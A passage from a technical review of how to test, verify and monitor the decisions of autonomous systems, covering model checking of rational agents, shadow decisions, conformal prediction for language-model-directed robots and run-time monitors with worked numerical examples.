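But the definition depends on how well the mission is described. In the group's example, a robot's explicit task is to bring back a gallon of milk from a shop. Crossing the street is an implicit task that arises only if the shop is on the other side, so the design specification may not include it. Not running people over is another implicit task, and it applies on every trip. If the mission is described only as bringing back milk, a robot that hits a cyclist but returns with the milk still counts as having worked.

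The group's members plainly did not want that robot. They noted that people readily explain their explicit goals but assume that everyone understands the others, such as the need to get survey data back for them to be worth anything. Unstated goals affect all six standards. Whoever writes a rule book has to think of them in advance. In the standards of beliefs, evidence and facts, "best" means best for some set of goals, which someone has to write down. A qualified human supplies many of these goals without being asked, just as a neighbour sent for milk does not need to be told about cyclists. This is the strongest argument for using people as the standard.

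Adding the unstated goals to the mission solves only part of the problem. Suppose the robot crosses the street without looking and injures someone on one trip in a hundred. On the other 99 trips it brings back the milk and hurts nobody, so it succeeds even at the expanded mission. A tester who watched 50 trips would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no accident, but one who examined the decision to cross could find the fault on the first trip.

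### Best strategies given beliefs

*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) mathematically formalizes the standard of judging a decision by the system's beliefs. To work out what a system needs to observe and know to succeed, Rakow defines what it means for a system to decide based on its beliefs.

In the model, a world is a network of states. The system and its surroundings choose actions at the same time, and the two actions together determine the next state. A belief is a set of worlds the system considers possible, each marked with the position the system thinks it is in. The system has a list of goals in order of priority. A strategy achieves level n if it meets every goal from the first to the nth whatever the surroundings do. One strategy dominates another if it achieves at least as high a level.

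Rakow then imagines the system trying strategies in the worlds it believes in. The actions that a dominant strategy would take at the current moment form the set bestAct(B). The system decides autonomously, in her sense, if its action belongs to this set. She compares the result with what a system could achieve if it saw the real world directly, which corresponds to the standard of facts. An autonomous system is optimal if seeing the facts perfectly would not let it reach a higher level.

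In her main example, two cars approach a junction from opposite directions. The autonomous car, Ego, has avoiding a collision as its first priority and turning across the other car's path as its second. A "hasty" car clears the junction before Ego turns, but turning in front of a "slow" one causes a collision. Ego cannot observe the type directly, but it can infer it from colour, because red cars are hasty and blue cars are slow. In one version, Ego's colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and Ego treats the readings as correct. An engineer who knows about the fault could leave Ego's beliefs unchanged and add a rule that reverses its choices, so that it turns if the other car seems blue and drives on if it seems red.

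| Approaching car | What Ego believes | Ego reasons from its belief | Ego follows the engineer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and hasty | Blue and slow | Drives on and misses a safe turn | Turns safely |
| Blue and slow | Red and hasty | Turns and collides | Drives on safely |

The car that reasons is correct both times when judged by beliefs and wrong both times when judged by facts. The opposite is true of the car that follows the rule. Rakow calls the rule-following car automatic, not autonomous, and concludes that autonomous decisions are not necessarily better.

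She still expects systems that reason from beliefs to cope better with new situations if their world model is sound, because a rule helps only in cases its author foresaw. The engineer's rule also stops working if a mechanic replaces the sensor. Ego would then detect a blue car as blue, follow the rule, and turn into its path. A tester who had passed the car before the repair would have to test it again, even though its decision logic had not changed.

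In another of Rakow's examples, Ego is always wrong about the other car's colour and about how red cars behave, but it acts as successfully as if it knew the truth. Good choices therefore do not require accurate beliefs. A tester who compared only the world model with reality would reject this car, even though it would pass a test of its actions alone.

Rakow also defines "best" differently from decision analysis. Her strategies have to work in every world the system considers possible, and she assigns no probabilities to those worlds. Suppose the blood-carrying aircraft considered both a full tank and an almost empty one possible. The best action would be to fly on in one world and to divert in the other, and the 0.1 per cent chance of an empty tank would count as much as the 99.9 per cent chance of a full one. Rakow regards such a system as unable to choose rationally. She suggests that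 its engineers add a sensor, improve its knowledge, or change its goals so that it takes the safe option when it is uncertain. With its goals changed in this way, the aircraft would divert, whereas under decision analysis, with the costs given earlier, it would fly on. Testers who agree to judge decisions by beliefs or evidence must therefore also agree on whether "best" means the best guaranteed outcome or the best average outcome.

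### The test oracle problem

Once testers have chosen a standard, they need a way to determine which decision is correct under it in each test. A test oracle is a means of judging whether an observed behaviour was correct. Many systems lack one, which is known as the test oracle problem. Testers can check a program that calculates square roots by squaring its answer, but they have no comparably simple check for an aircraft's decision about whether to divert. The 2014 working group listed uncertainty about the correct action among the reasons existing tools do not suit autonomous systems.

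Rules are the easiest test oracle to use because a program can check flight records against them, even for millions of simulated flights. The rules must cover every case without contradicting each other, and the check cannot detect a rule that is itself wrong.

To judge a decision by the system's beliefs, testers need to read its world model at the moment of the decision, which may be impossible if the system is one large learned component. They also need a ranked list of goals and a way to calculate the best action. Mathematical proofs about decision logic often use this standard because it leaves out the sensors. But the calculation can be enormous. In the worst case, the running time of Rakow's method grows as a double exponential, roughly 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the goals written as a logical formula. This rises from 256 when n is 3 to about 4.3 billion when n is 5. She intends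 the method for simple models early in a design.

Judging a decision by the evidence requires a full record of the sensor data, an estimate of how often each kind of fault produces each kind of reading, and a value for every outcome. In effect, the testers have to build a second decision-maker better than the one they are testing. They have some advantages over the aircraft's designers, because their version can use a much larger computer and spend hours on a choice that the aircraft makes in a second.

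In a simulator, the testers know the facts because they set them. On a real flight, someone has to measure them independently, for instance by draining the tank after landing. The testers also have to decide whether to excuse a wrong choice caused by a fault the aircraft could not have detected.

A panel of qualified people can judge cases that nobody has written rules for, but only slowly. If three officers each spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 situations in the earlier landing example, they would need 2,500 hours in total. They would sometimes disagree, and the testers would have to make sure the officers saw only what the aircraft had sensed.

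Mission success is the easiest result to judge, but testers have to run the whole mission to see it, and run it many times if they want to average out luck. Those runs also test how well the machine carries out its decisions, so they don't check the decisions separately.

In many cases, testers can judge decisions without panels or probability estimates. If the sensors report everything that matters and the software interprets them correctly, the best action is the same whether judged by the system's beliefs, the evidence or the facts, so testers can rely on the simulator's record of the truth. They can then introduce faults one at a time, such as a gauge reading that drops to 8 litres, and use panels and probability estimates only when the three standards give different answers. They can also require an acceptable decision instead of the best one, as Costello did with his clearance envelope.

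## Proving properties of decision logic before use

Testers can only sample the situations an autonomous system will face, but they can sometimes examine every choice its decision logic could make. They do this with a model checker, which starts a program in its initial state, follows every step the program could take next, and repeats this from each new state until there are no new states left. In each state, it checks whether a given property holds. If the property fails, the model checker outputs the steps that led to the failure, called a counterexample. If the search finds no failure, the property holds in every possible run, including runs no tester would have thought of.

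Proving a program's properties before use works only if the program has a manageable number of states. A whole autonomous system has far too many, but its decision logic alone may have few enough, especially if programmers write it as a rational agent.

### Rational agents

A rational agent is a program that has explicit reasons for its choices. The most common design is BDI, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. All three are lists of data that a tester can read.

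The programmer also gives the agent plans for what to do when it has a certain goal and certain beliefs. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes that it has money but no food, its plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record that it has eaten. If the agent does something odd, a tester can look up which goal and beliefs triggered the plan, a record that a neural network doesn't provide.

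The agent usually directs ordinary control software. In an uncrewed aircraft, it would choose the destination, leave the flying to the autopilot, and step in again only if something unexpected happened. The agent works with beliefs instead of raw sensor readings. For example, the control software may measure a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent receives only a belief about whether a thruster is broken. This keeps the number of states small, because a single yes-or-no belief replaces an unlimited range of pressures.

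### Checking choices without modelling the world

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes how to model check such an agent. The tool, AJPF, runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to any earlier point and try a different path. The paths include different orders in which parts of the program might run. An untested order stopped Remote Agent in 1999. The check happens before the agent is used, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation (*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, 2026).

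Dennis and colleagues write properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some future moment". They also use B for what the agent believes, I for what it intends, and A for the action it has just taken.

A conventional safety property is □¬bad, or "nothing bad ever happens". To prove this about a real machine, engineers need a model of everything that could affect it, such as the weather, the road surface and other people. No such model is exact. Dennis and colleagues add that the model's assumptions tend to be deep in the code, where the people relying on the proof can't see them. They replace the property with □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This property judges decisions by the system's beliefs, the second of the six standards of correctness, and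 engineers can check it without a model of the world.

Fisher and colleagues also defend the change by comparing the agent with a pilot. Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can check whether an agent will do so.

Fisher and colleagues express the rule against knowingly choosing danger as B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ, meaning that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. AJPF cannot check the rule in this general form because its language allows only simple facts after B, not statements about the future. Engineers instead write a property for each dangerous action. For a car's cruise control, Dennis and colleagues use □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), meaning that whenever the agent accelerates the car, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front.

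The agent's beliefs still depend on what its sensors report, so the model checker has to supply those reports. Dennis and colleagues read the code to list every perception the agent could receive, then replace the sensors with a routine that picks perceptions at random. AJPF explores every option at each random choice, so it covers cases where an action works and where it fails, without estimating how likely each is. To limit the number of cases, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions change only when the agent acts.

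### A small example by hand

Suppose that an uncrewed helicopter is approaching a landing site, and that its agent has three yes-or-no beliefs: the site is clear, the wind is within limits, and fuel is low. The agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If fuel is low and the site is clear, land.
2. If the site is clear and the wind is within limits, land.
3. If fuel is low, go back for fuel.
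4. Otherwise, break off and look for another site.

The helicopter must never land unless it believes that the site is clear and the wind is within limits. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", this is □(A land ⇒ (B clear ∧ B wind)). Three beliefs have 2³, or eight, combinations:

| Site clear? | Wind within limits? | Fuel low? | Rule | Action | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Land | Yes |
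| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Land | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Land | **No** |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | Break off | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Go back for fuel | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | Break off | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Go back for fuel | Yes |
| No | No | No | 4 | Break off | Yes |

The violation is in the third row. Rule 1 was meant to send a helicopter low on fuel to the nearest clear site, but whoever wrote it forgot about the wind. A tester could easily miss this fault because it appears only when the wind is too strong and fuel is low at the same time. If she tested the ideal case and then introduced an obstruction, a strong wind and low fuel one at a time, all four tests would pass.

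Deleting rule 1 fixes the fault. In the third row, the helicopter now goes back for fuel under rule 3. In the first row, it still lands, but under rule 2. The other six rows stay the same, so the property holds in all eight.

A helicopter that never landed anywhere would also satisfy this property, so the engineers need a second property to show that the helicopter does its job. They could require it to land whenever it believes the site is clear and the wind is within limits. The repaired rules satisfy this too. However, neither property shows that going back for fuel is wise. If the helicopter had too little fuel to get back, landing in a strong wind might be less dangerous than trying to return, but the agent has no belief about whether it can get back. Adding that belief would double the table to 16 rows.

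This agent has no memory, so eight rows cover every flight. Most real agents remember things, such as having already abandoned a manoeuvre, so the model checker must check the order in which beliefs change as well as their combinations.

### A rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car

Dennis and colleagues applied their method to three systems. The simplest is a robot that searches a nine-square grid for a person buried by an earthquake. AJPF verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also verified that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

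Neither result proves that the robot will find the person. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is, and the person stays still. The conclusion then follows by logic, with no further model checking. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. In a conventional model, the assumption that the person stays still might be an unnoticed detail of the simulation, but here it is explicit in the theorem.

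The satellites are a more realistic test, because their programmers had not written the code with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and, if a fuel line breaks, switch the affected thruster to its other line. The team had already tested the software in simulation, using a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures, and on physical models that people pushed off course. Model checking still found cases that the plans did not cover. In one, the satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the satellite had repaired it. The programmers added plans for both. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug, in which a satellite given a new position while recovering from a broken fuel line could try to go to two places at once.

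The table gives some of Dennis and colleagues' results, which they obtained on a laptop. The last two rows are for a separate agent that assigns the satellites their positions.

| What AJPF verified | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thrusters fail. If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | 33 | 10 s |
| One thruster can fail. If planning and manoeuvres succeed and switching fuel lines always cures the fault, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
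| All three thrusters can fail. If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The coordinating agent never believes it has put two satellites at the left of a line. | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all the satellites respond, then whenever the coordinating agent believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line. | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

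The checks took a long time for so few states. The longest averaged about three and a half states a second, partly because AJPF runs the real program instead of a simplified version. Each extra yes-or-no belief can double the number of states, so adding ten could multiply it by 1,024. At the same speed, a 79-minute check would then take about 56 days. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the one-thruster result to all three thrusters, there were too many states to generate in a reasonable time. In most of their checks, they had to choose by hand which perceptions to include, and each result holds only for those perceptions.

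The third system is a car with adaptive cruise control. It has beliefs about whether it is a safe distance from the car in front, whether it is at the speed limit, and whether the driver is accelerating or braking. AJPF checked every combination of these beliefs, including that the driver was accelerating and braking at once, which a faulty sensor could report. The car never accelerated unless it believed the distance was safe. A more complex version, which follows the UK Highway Code on overtaking, changed lanes only when it believed the move was safe.

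Model checking can also reveal problems in the rules an agent has to follow. Fisher and colleagues translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into logic and verified an uncrewed aircraft's agent against them. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, and a second requires it to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. Taken literally, the two formulas conflict if an aircraft turning near an aerodrome meets another head-on. A programmer has to specify which rule matters more, although pilots would already know.

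### What the proof assumes about sensors and actuators

A successful check proves that the agent's code satisfies the stated property for every sequence of the perceptions supplied. How much it assumes about the hardware depends on the property. The satellite provides an example of each kind:

| Claim | What it assumes about the hardware |
|---|---|
| If the satellite believes it is off its path, it will form an intention to return. | Nothing |
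| The satellite will eventually believe it is in position. | The planning software always supplies a plan, and after carrying it out the satellite comes to believe that it has arrived. |
| The satellite will eventually be in position. | The same, and its sensors never report that it is in position when it isn't. |

Only the claim in the top row is purely about decisions. It would hold even if every thruster were broken, because a satellite can intend to return without being able to. The mission check covers whether the thrusters can move it there, and connecting the proof about the agent to a model of the satellite's motion takes further work.

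The accuracy of the satellite's beliefs must be checked separately. Fisher and colleagues distinguish whether a system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, and their proofs cover only the choices. A proof could show that the blood-carrying aircraft with the broken fuel gauge always diverts when it believes it is short of fuel, but the aircraft would still divert with 30 litres in the tank.

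The proof also depends on the list of perceptions. Dennis and colleagues compiled theirs by hand and would like to automate this so that nobody overlooks a perception. For the satellites, they also assumed that no messages arrived corrupted or came from unknown senders, so the results don't cover an attacker who sends false orders.

### Decision logic that is not written as an agent

One objection is that hardly anyone writes decision logic as a rational agent. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a survey of practitioners, although the answers date from April to June 2019. Respondents described 58 autonomous components, of which 35 per cent used explicit rules, 22 per cent planning systems, 18 per cent statistical methods and only 12 per cent machine learning.

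The large share of explicit rules is weaker support for model checking than it seems, because "rule-based" covers any explicit program logic, most of which is not a BDI agent. AJPF also requires an agent language that runs on Java, but only 10 of the 97 respondents to the question about programming languages used Java in deployed code, while 35 used C. The survey may also understate the use of machine learning, even for 2019, because 40 per cent of respondents worked in the space industry and only 9 per cent in the car industry.

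The survey suggests that engineers rarely used automated analysis of any kind. Thirty-four respondents chose from a list the methods they used to verify autonomous components during development. Simulation-based testing accounted for 20 per cent, unit and integration testing for 19 per cent, and manual reviews for 18 per cent. Automated model analysis, the category that would include model checking, came last with 3 per cent. Respondents could choose several methods, and 19 per cent of 34 is not a whole number, so these are probably shares of all the answers. Automated analysis had a larger share, 10 per cent, for verifying software models, and some respondents said they used the model checkers UPPAAL and PRISM. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

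One reply to the objection is that the agent need not make all the decisions. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a design in which a BDI agent supervises a learned or reactive controller, blocks its unsafe actions and orders alternatives. They apply it to a small wheeled robot that photographs radioactive areas of a nuclear plant, where the safety system has to be physically separate from the controls. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a similar design for robots that use ROS, a common framework for robot software. A BDI agent acts as the safety function, and AJPF checks that its behaviour meets the formal safety requirements.

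The landing helicopter shows why this can work. Suppose a neural network proposes whether to land, break off or go back for fuel, and the agent blocks any landing unless it believes the site is clear and the wind is within limits. The proof treats the network's proposal as another input, so nobody needs to know how the network reaches it. With three possible proposals and eight combinations of beliefs, the model checker has 24 cases to try.

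However, the proof then covers only what the supervisor blocks. TALOS rejected usable desert landing sites, and a supervisor that only prevented unsafe landings would not have stopped it from doing so. The supervisor also depends on correct inputs. If a learned vision system mistakes a cable for a shadow, the supervisor will treat the site as clear and allow the landing. The learned parts therefore still need their own testing and monitoring.

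### Choosing a technique

Engineers therefore have to decide where model checking is worth the effort. Farrell and colleagues offer some guidance from a June 2024 workshop of 30 people. One group there scored each system from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open its environment is, how complex its software and perception are, how strictly regulators control its industry, and how quickly a person would have to take over. The group also scored how much each system needs properties such as safety, security and fairness. Plotting the scores around a circle gives each system a shape. If engineers plotted verification techniques in the same way, they could compare the shapes to see quickly which technique suited which system.

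The group admits that its scores are subjective, and it plotted only the systems, not the techniques, so the comparison is still a proposal. All the systems in the workshop's case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, but their scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. Even among these researchers' 11 case studies, the report lists model checking for only two, the nuclear inspection robot and a household assistant.

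Farrell and colleagues advise engineers to identify the questions that formal methods can answer best before using them. In some systems, formal methods can give strong guarantees about the decision-making part, while in others they are more useful alongside testing, simulation or monitoring during operation. For a new system, Farrell and colleagues suggest starting with a planner, a safety supervisor and an adaptive control loop, then adding a BDI agent for goals and decisions that people will want explained. They also recommend logging the agent's deliberations, which would give investigators a record of its beliefs at each decision.

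## Testing and monitoring decisions that cannot be proved correct

A model checker can search a rational agent's choices because the agent has few beliefs and its code is readable. A neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has neither advantage, and some planners written as ordinary code have too many states to search. Testers of these systems need other evidence. Before deployment, they can work out what drives a system's decisions or search for situations where its behaviour changes from correct to incorrect. During operation, a second program can measure how doubtful each decision is or override a dangerous one.

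### Finding out what drives the decisions

Porter and colleagues explain that engineers can infer an aircraft's untested behaviour from tests at the extremes because they know which physical quantities determine how it flies. Testers of a learned system don't know which quantities its decisions depend on. Suppose a self-driving car learns to drive on roads where the ground always rises at the edge, to a kerb or a bank. It may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge. It would then pass every test on such roads, but drive off a road with a cliff at its edge.

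Porter and colleagues proposed in 2020 that testers start by building a decision model, a description of which information changes what the system does and how. If the software consists of readable rules, testers can get the model by studying the design. If it is one large neural network, they have to feed it many inputs and map which features change the output. Many systems fall in between, with neural networks as modules that pass each other readable quantities, such as edges, shapes and objects. Testers can then feed made-up values into each module alone, and later into increasingly long chains of modules, because modules that work alone may fail together.

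The second step is a quick review to catch obvious failures. If the model shows that a car finds the edge of the road only by the painted lines, an expert can predict that the car will fail on gravel, and the designers can start again without running more tests.

The third step is to verify and validate the model. Testers use it to predict what the system will do in new situations, then try to prove the predictions wrong in simulation and in live trials, which also check the simulation. The most useful tests are those for which rival models predict different behaviour. For example, a car that follows painted lines and a car that follows the raised kerb behave identically on streets that have both, so testers would learn more from a single road with a painted edge and a ditch instead of a kerb than from a thousand kilometres of such streets. Finally, officials accredit the model, which means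 they accept it as good enough for a stated use.

An unpredicted success counts against the testers' model of the system as much as an unpredicted failure does, because both show that the testers have misunderstood the system. Porter and colleagues think that unpredictable behaviour may cause more trouble in the long run than bad behaviour that people can explain, since operators can plan around a known weakness.

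The proposal is hardest to apply where testers need it most. A robot's choices affect what it senses next, so testers need a simulator as well as recorded data. To judge whether the simulator is realistic enough, they have to know which features of the world affect the robot's decisions, which is what they wanted to learn from the decision model. Live testing avoids this circularity but is very expensive. Porter and colleagues had also met a commercial obstacle, as some programmes refused either to explain how their systems made decisions or to let testers attach recording equipment.

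### Recording decisions before allowing them

Some systems are too dangerous to test in real conditions and too complicated to simulate well. One example from Porter and colleagues is a robot neurosurgeon. Hospitals have the same difficulty with trainee surgeons, who start with low-risk tasks under supervision while their seniors ask what they would do in the harder ones. Porter and colleagues propose treating machines similarly:

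1. Developers build all the system's capabilities, but testers certify only the least risky useful one. An autonomous fighter aircraft might enter service for reconnaissance only.
2. On real reconnaissance flights, the software also works out what it would have done with a riskier capability, such as electronic attack on enemy equipment. It records this "shadow" decision and the conditions at the time, but does not act on it.
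3. Evaluators review the shadow decisions. If these are good enough, officials approve the riskier capability, at first with a person authorizing each use.
4. As the record improves, officials reduce the supervision and move on to the next capability.

A shadow decision tests the system's decision-making almost in isolation, because the decision is not carried out and execution cannot affect the result. Shadow decisions also partly answer the objection that testers don't know how often each kind of case occurs, since real missions supply cases at their real frequencies. If evaluators found no unacceptable decisions among 300 independent ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of unacceptable decisions on such missions was below 1 per cent. A system with a 1 per cent rate would make 300 decisions with none unacceptable only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99^300).

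However, the record contains only the first decision in any chain. If the aircraft had really attacked, the enemy would have reacted, and the aircraft would have had to make a second decision. The evaluators also still need a test oracle to judge each decision.

### Searching for the boundary between correct and incorrect

A mature self-driving car makes so few serious mistakes that random tests rarely find one. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) describes how to search directly for the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, which it calls a decision manifold.

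Litton and colleagues took their scenario from the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file when the automation disengages. In September 2019, Zoox reported that a backup driver had taken over because the car misjudged whether a vehicle cutting into its lane would yield. The researchers recreated this kind of encounter in CARLA, a driving simulator. A second car changes lanes near the car under test, and a third may force the second into the car under test. The search looks for two nearly identical paths for the second car, one that ends in a collision with the car under test and one that does not. Requiring a nearly identical safe path excludes cases in which another car simply rams the car under test.

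The search uses the cross-entropy method, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidate paths at random from probability distributions for the second car's positions and accelerations.
2. Give each candidate a score, where lower is better.
3. Keep the best-scoring candidates and shift the distributions towards them.
4. Draw a new batch from the shifted distributions, and stop when a pair meets all the conditions.

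Each candidate pair of paths has the score S = 3C + 2G + 2D + V + R. C favours short paths, G requires positive speeds, D favours pairs whose paths are close together, and V favours pairs unlike those already found. R is zero if the pair obeys the fixed rules and very large if it breaks one, such as the rule that one path must crash and the other must not.

Litton and colleagues then trained classifiers on 770 paths without a collision and 210 with one, including some further from the boundary. Each classifier used the cars' relative positions, speeds and accelerations from three seconds to one second before a possible collision to predict whether it would happen. The best was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees. It detected 99 per cent of the collisions, and 95 per cent of its warnings were correct. Earlier predictions were less accurate, but still useful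 five seconds ahead. A random forest trained only on the near-identical pairs misclassified one of 520 routine lane changes, so the patterns it learned close to the boundary mostly applied further away too.

These results come from favourable conditions. The classifiers received exact positions from the simulator, with no sensor error. The researchers also counted back from a known collision time, which nobody has in advance on a road. Collisions made up 21 per cent of the data. If one real lane change in 10,000 led to a collision, a million lane changes would include 100 collisions, but an error rate of one in 520 would add about 1,900 false alarms.

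The method also does not evaluate decisions separately from outcomes, because its labels record only whether the car collided. Testers would have to examine each pair of runs to find out whether the car's choice was at fault, although this is easier when the two runs differ so little.

### A set of acceptable next steps

Many learned systems attach a confidence figure to each option, but a figure of 80 per cent does not mean that the option is correct 80 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction turns such figures into a set of options that contains the correct one with a known probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots directed by language models, in a method called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The language model proposes several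 next steps and gives each a confidence figure, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining step if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

To set the threshold, the developers collect N calibration situations in which they know the correct option. Write f(x, y) for the model's confidence in option y in situation x. Each calibration situation gets a score of 1 − f(x, y), where y is the correct option, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. The developers choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. They then take the score in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the set of acceptable next steps in a new situation x is

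C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}

and the coverage guarantee is

P(the correct option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose there are 19 calibration situations and the developers accept an error rate of 10 per cent. Then k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. With two bowls on the counter, the model might give 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.37 to the metal one and 0.15 to everything else. Both bowls are in the set, so the robot asks. With only the plastic bowl there, the model might give it 0.86, so the robot goes ahead.

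The guarantee holds because the new situation comes from the same source as the other 19. Its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. If it is, the correct option passes the threshold. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model is, but a poor model produces larger sets, so its robot asks for help more often. A lower error rate needs more data. At 1 per cent, 19 situations are too few to exclude any option, and the developers would need at least 99.

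The guarantee is an average over situations, so the robot could be wrong more often in one kind of kitchen than in another. The guarantee fails if the robot moves somewhere unlike the places where the developers collected their data. Errors can also build up over a long task. If ten independent steps each have 90 per cent coverage, all ten will be covered only 35 per cent of the time. KnowNo avoids this by giving each calibration task a single score, based on the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

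KnowNo's coverage guarantee applies to the robot's choice, not its physical execution. A robot that correctly chooses the plastic bowl and then drops it has not violated the guarantee. Ren and colleagues also give a guarantee for task completion, but it assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses and that the text given to the language model fully describes the objects. KnowNo therefore checks decisions with a stated error rate, but it does not check perception or whether the mission succeeds.

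### Monitor, switching condition and fallback

The supervising agent that blocks a neural network's unsafe landings is a form of run-time assurance, in which a verified component replaces dangerous commands with safe ones. A monitor checks the machine's state and its next command, a switching condition defines when to intervene, and a trusted fallback behaviour then takes over, such as hovering, stopping or flying home. Porter and colleagues describe such software that the US Air Force was developing for tests of autonomous aircraft. If the aircraft broke a limit, for instance by leaving a permitted area, the safety software would take control from the software under test. A human operator can do the same job if there is enough time to react.

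The switching condition has to trigger while the fallback can still work. Suppose an uncrewed rotorcraft must not cross a boundary, and its fallback is to brake and hover. If it flies at speed v, takes time t to respond, decelerates at a, and knows its position to within m metres, the monitor must intervene when the distance to the boundary falls to

D = vt + v²/2a + m.

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, D is 10 + 50 + 5, or 65 metres. If a heavy load cuts the deceleration to 2.5, D rises to 95 metres, and a monitor still set to 65 metres would act too late even though nobody had changed the software. The monitor's limit therefore depends on how well the aircraft brakes, which the mission check has to establish.

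### Checking a language model's search plans

A monitor of this kind cannot detect a plan that is safe but pointless. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor for the decision itself, in a system of small uncrewed aircraft that search for missing people. When a camera detects a possible clue, such as a backpack, a language model describes it, rates its relevance, proposes areas to search next, and decides which aircraft should go or whether to ask a person. A separate program, the cognition envelope, checks the proposed areas before any aircraft acts on them. One part estimates whether the missing person could be there, and the other checks how much time and battery power the search would take.

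The first part divides the map into cells and gives each a value p = R × A. R measures how easily the person could have reached the cell since the last sighting, given the terrain and the person's age and fitness. A measures how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. The program combines the cells into search areas, adjusts for size, and gives each area a score q, with the scores adding up to 1.

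It then compares the proposed area with the others in two ways. The rank r runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring area to 1 for the highest. The ratio ρ is the proposed area's score divided by the highest score. If both r and ρ reach their thresholds, the envelope accepts the plan. If they don't, but at least one reaches a separate alert threshold, the envelope sends the plan to a person. Otherwise, it rejects the plan. The thresholds become looser as the model becomes less certain. The program measures this uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ q log q / log K, where K is the number of areas. H is 0 when one area has all the probability and 1 when all areas are equally likely.

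For example, suppose that both acceptance thresholds fall from 0.8 when H is 0 to 0.4 when H is 1, and that the alert thresholds are lower. Suppose also that the language model proposes the second-best of four areas, so r is 0.67.

| Scores of the four areas | H | Acceptance threshold | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.60 | Accept |
| 0.85, 0.09, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.11 | Ask a person |

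The proposed area has the same rank in both rows, but only the ratio shows that in the second row it is far less likely than the best area.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the design on ten written scenarios, five of them based on real searches. They varied the clue, the weather, the state of the aircraft and the time since the last sighting. The language model judged the relevance of clues correctly in 57 of 60 cases and never accepted an irrelevant one, so the researchers concentrated the envelope on the search plans. They describe 350 tests but report results for 360. These are the results when the probability model ignored the new clue:

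| Where the clue was | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

When the probability model took the clue's location into account, the envelope accepted more plans in both groups. That is reasonable if the clue is real, but using the clue makes the envelope less independent, because the same language model decides whether a clue is relevant enough to update the probabilities. If it mistook a stranger's hat for the missing child's, the probabilities would rise around the hat, and the envelope would tend to accept a plan to search there.

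The percentages also measure how often the envelope accepted the language model's decisions, not how often it was right to accept or reject them. A rejection might have prevented a wasted flight or ruled out the only good lead. To tell which, the researchers would need scenarios where they knew the missing person's location.

### Safe decisions and a lost mission

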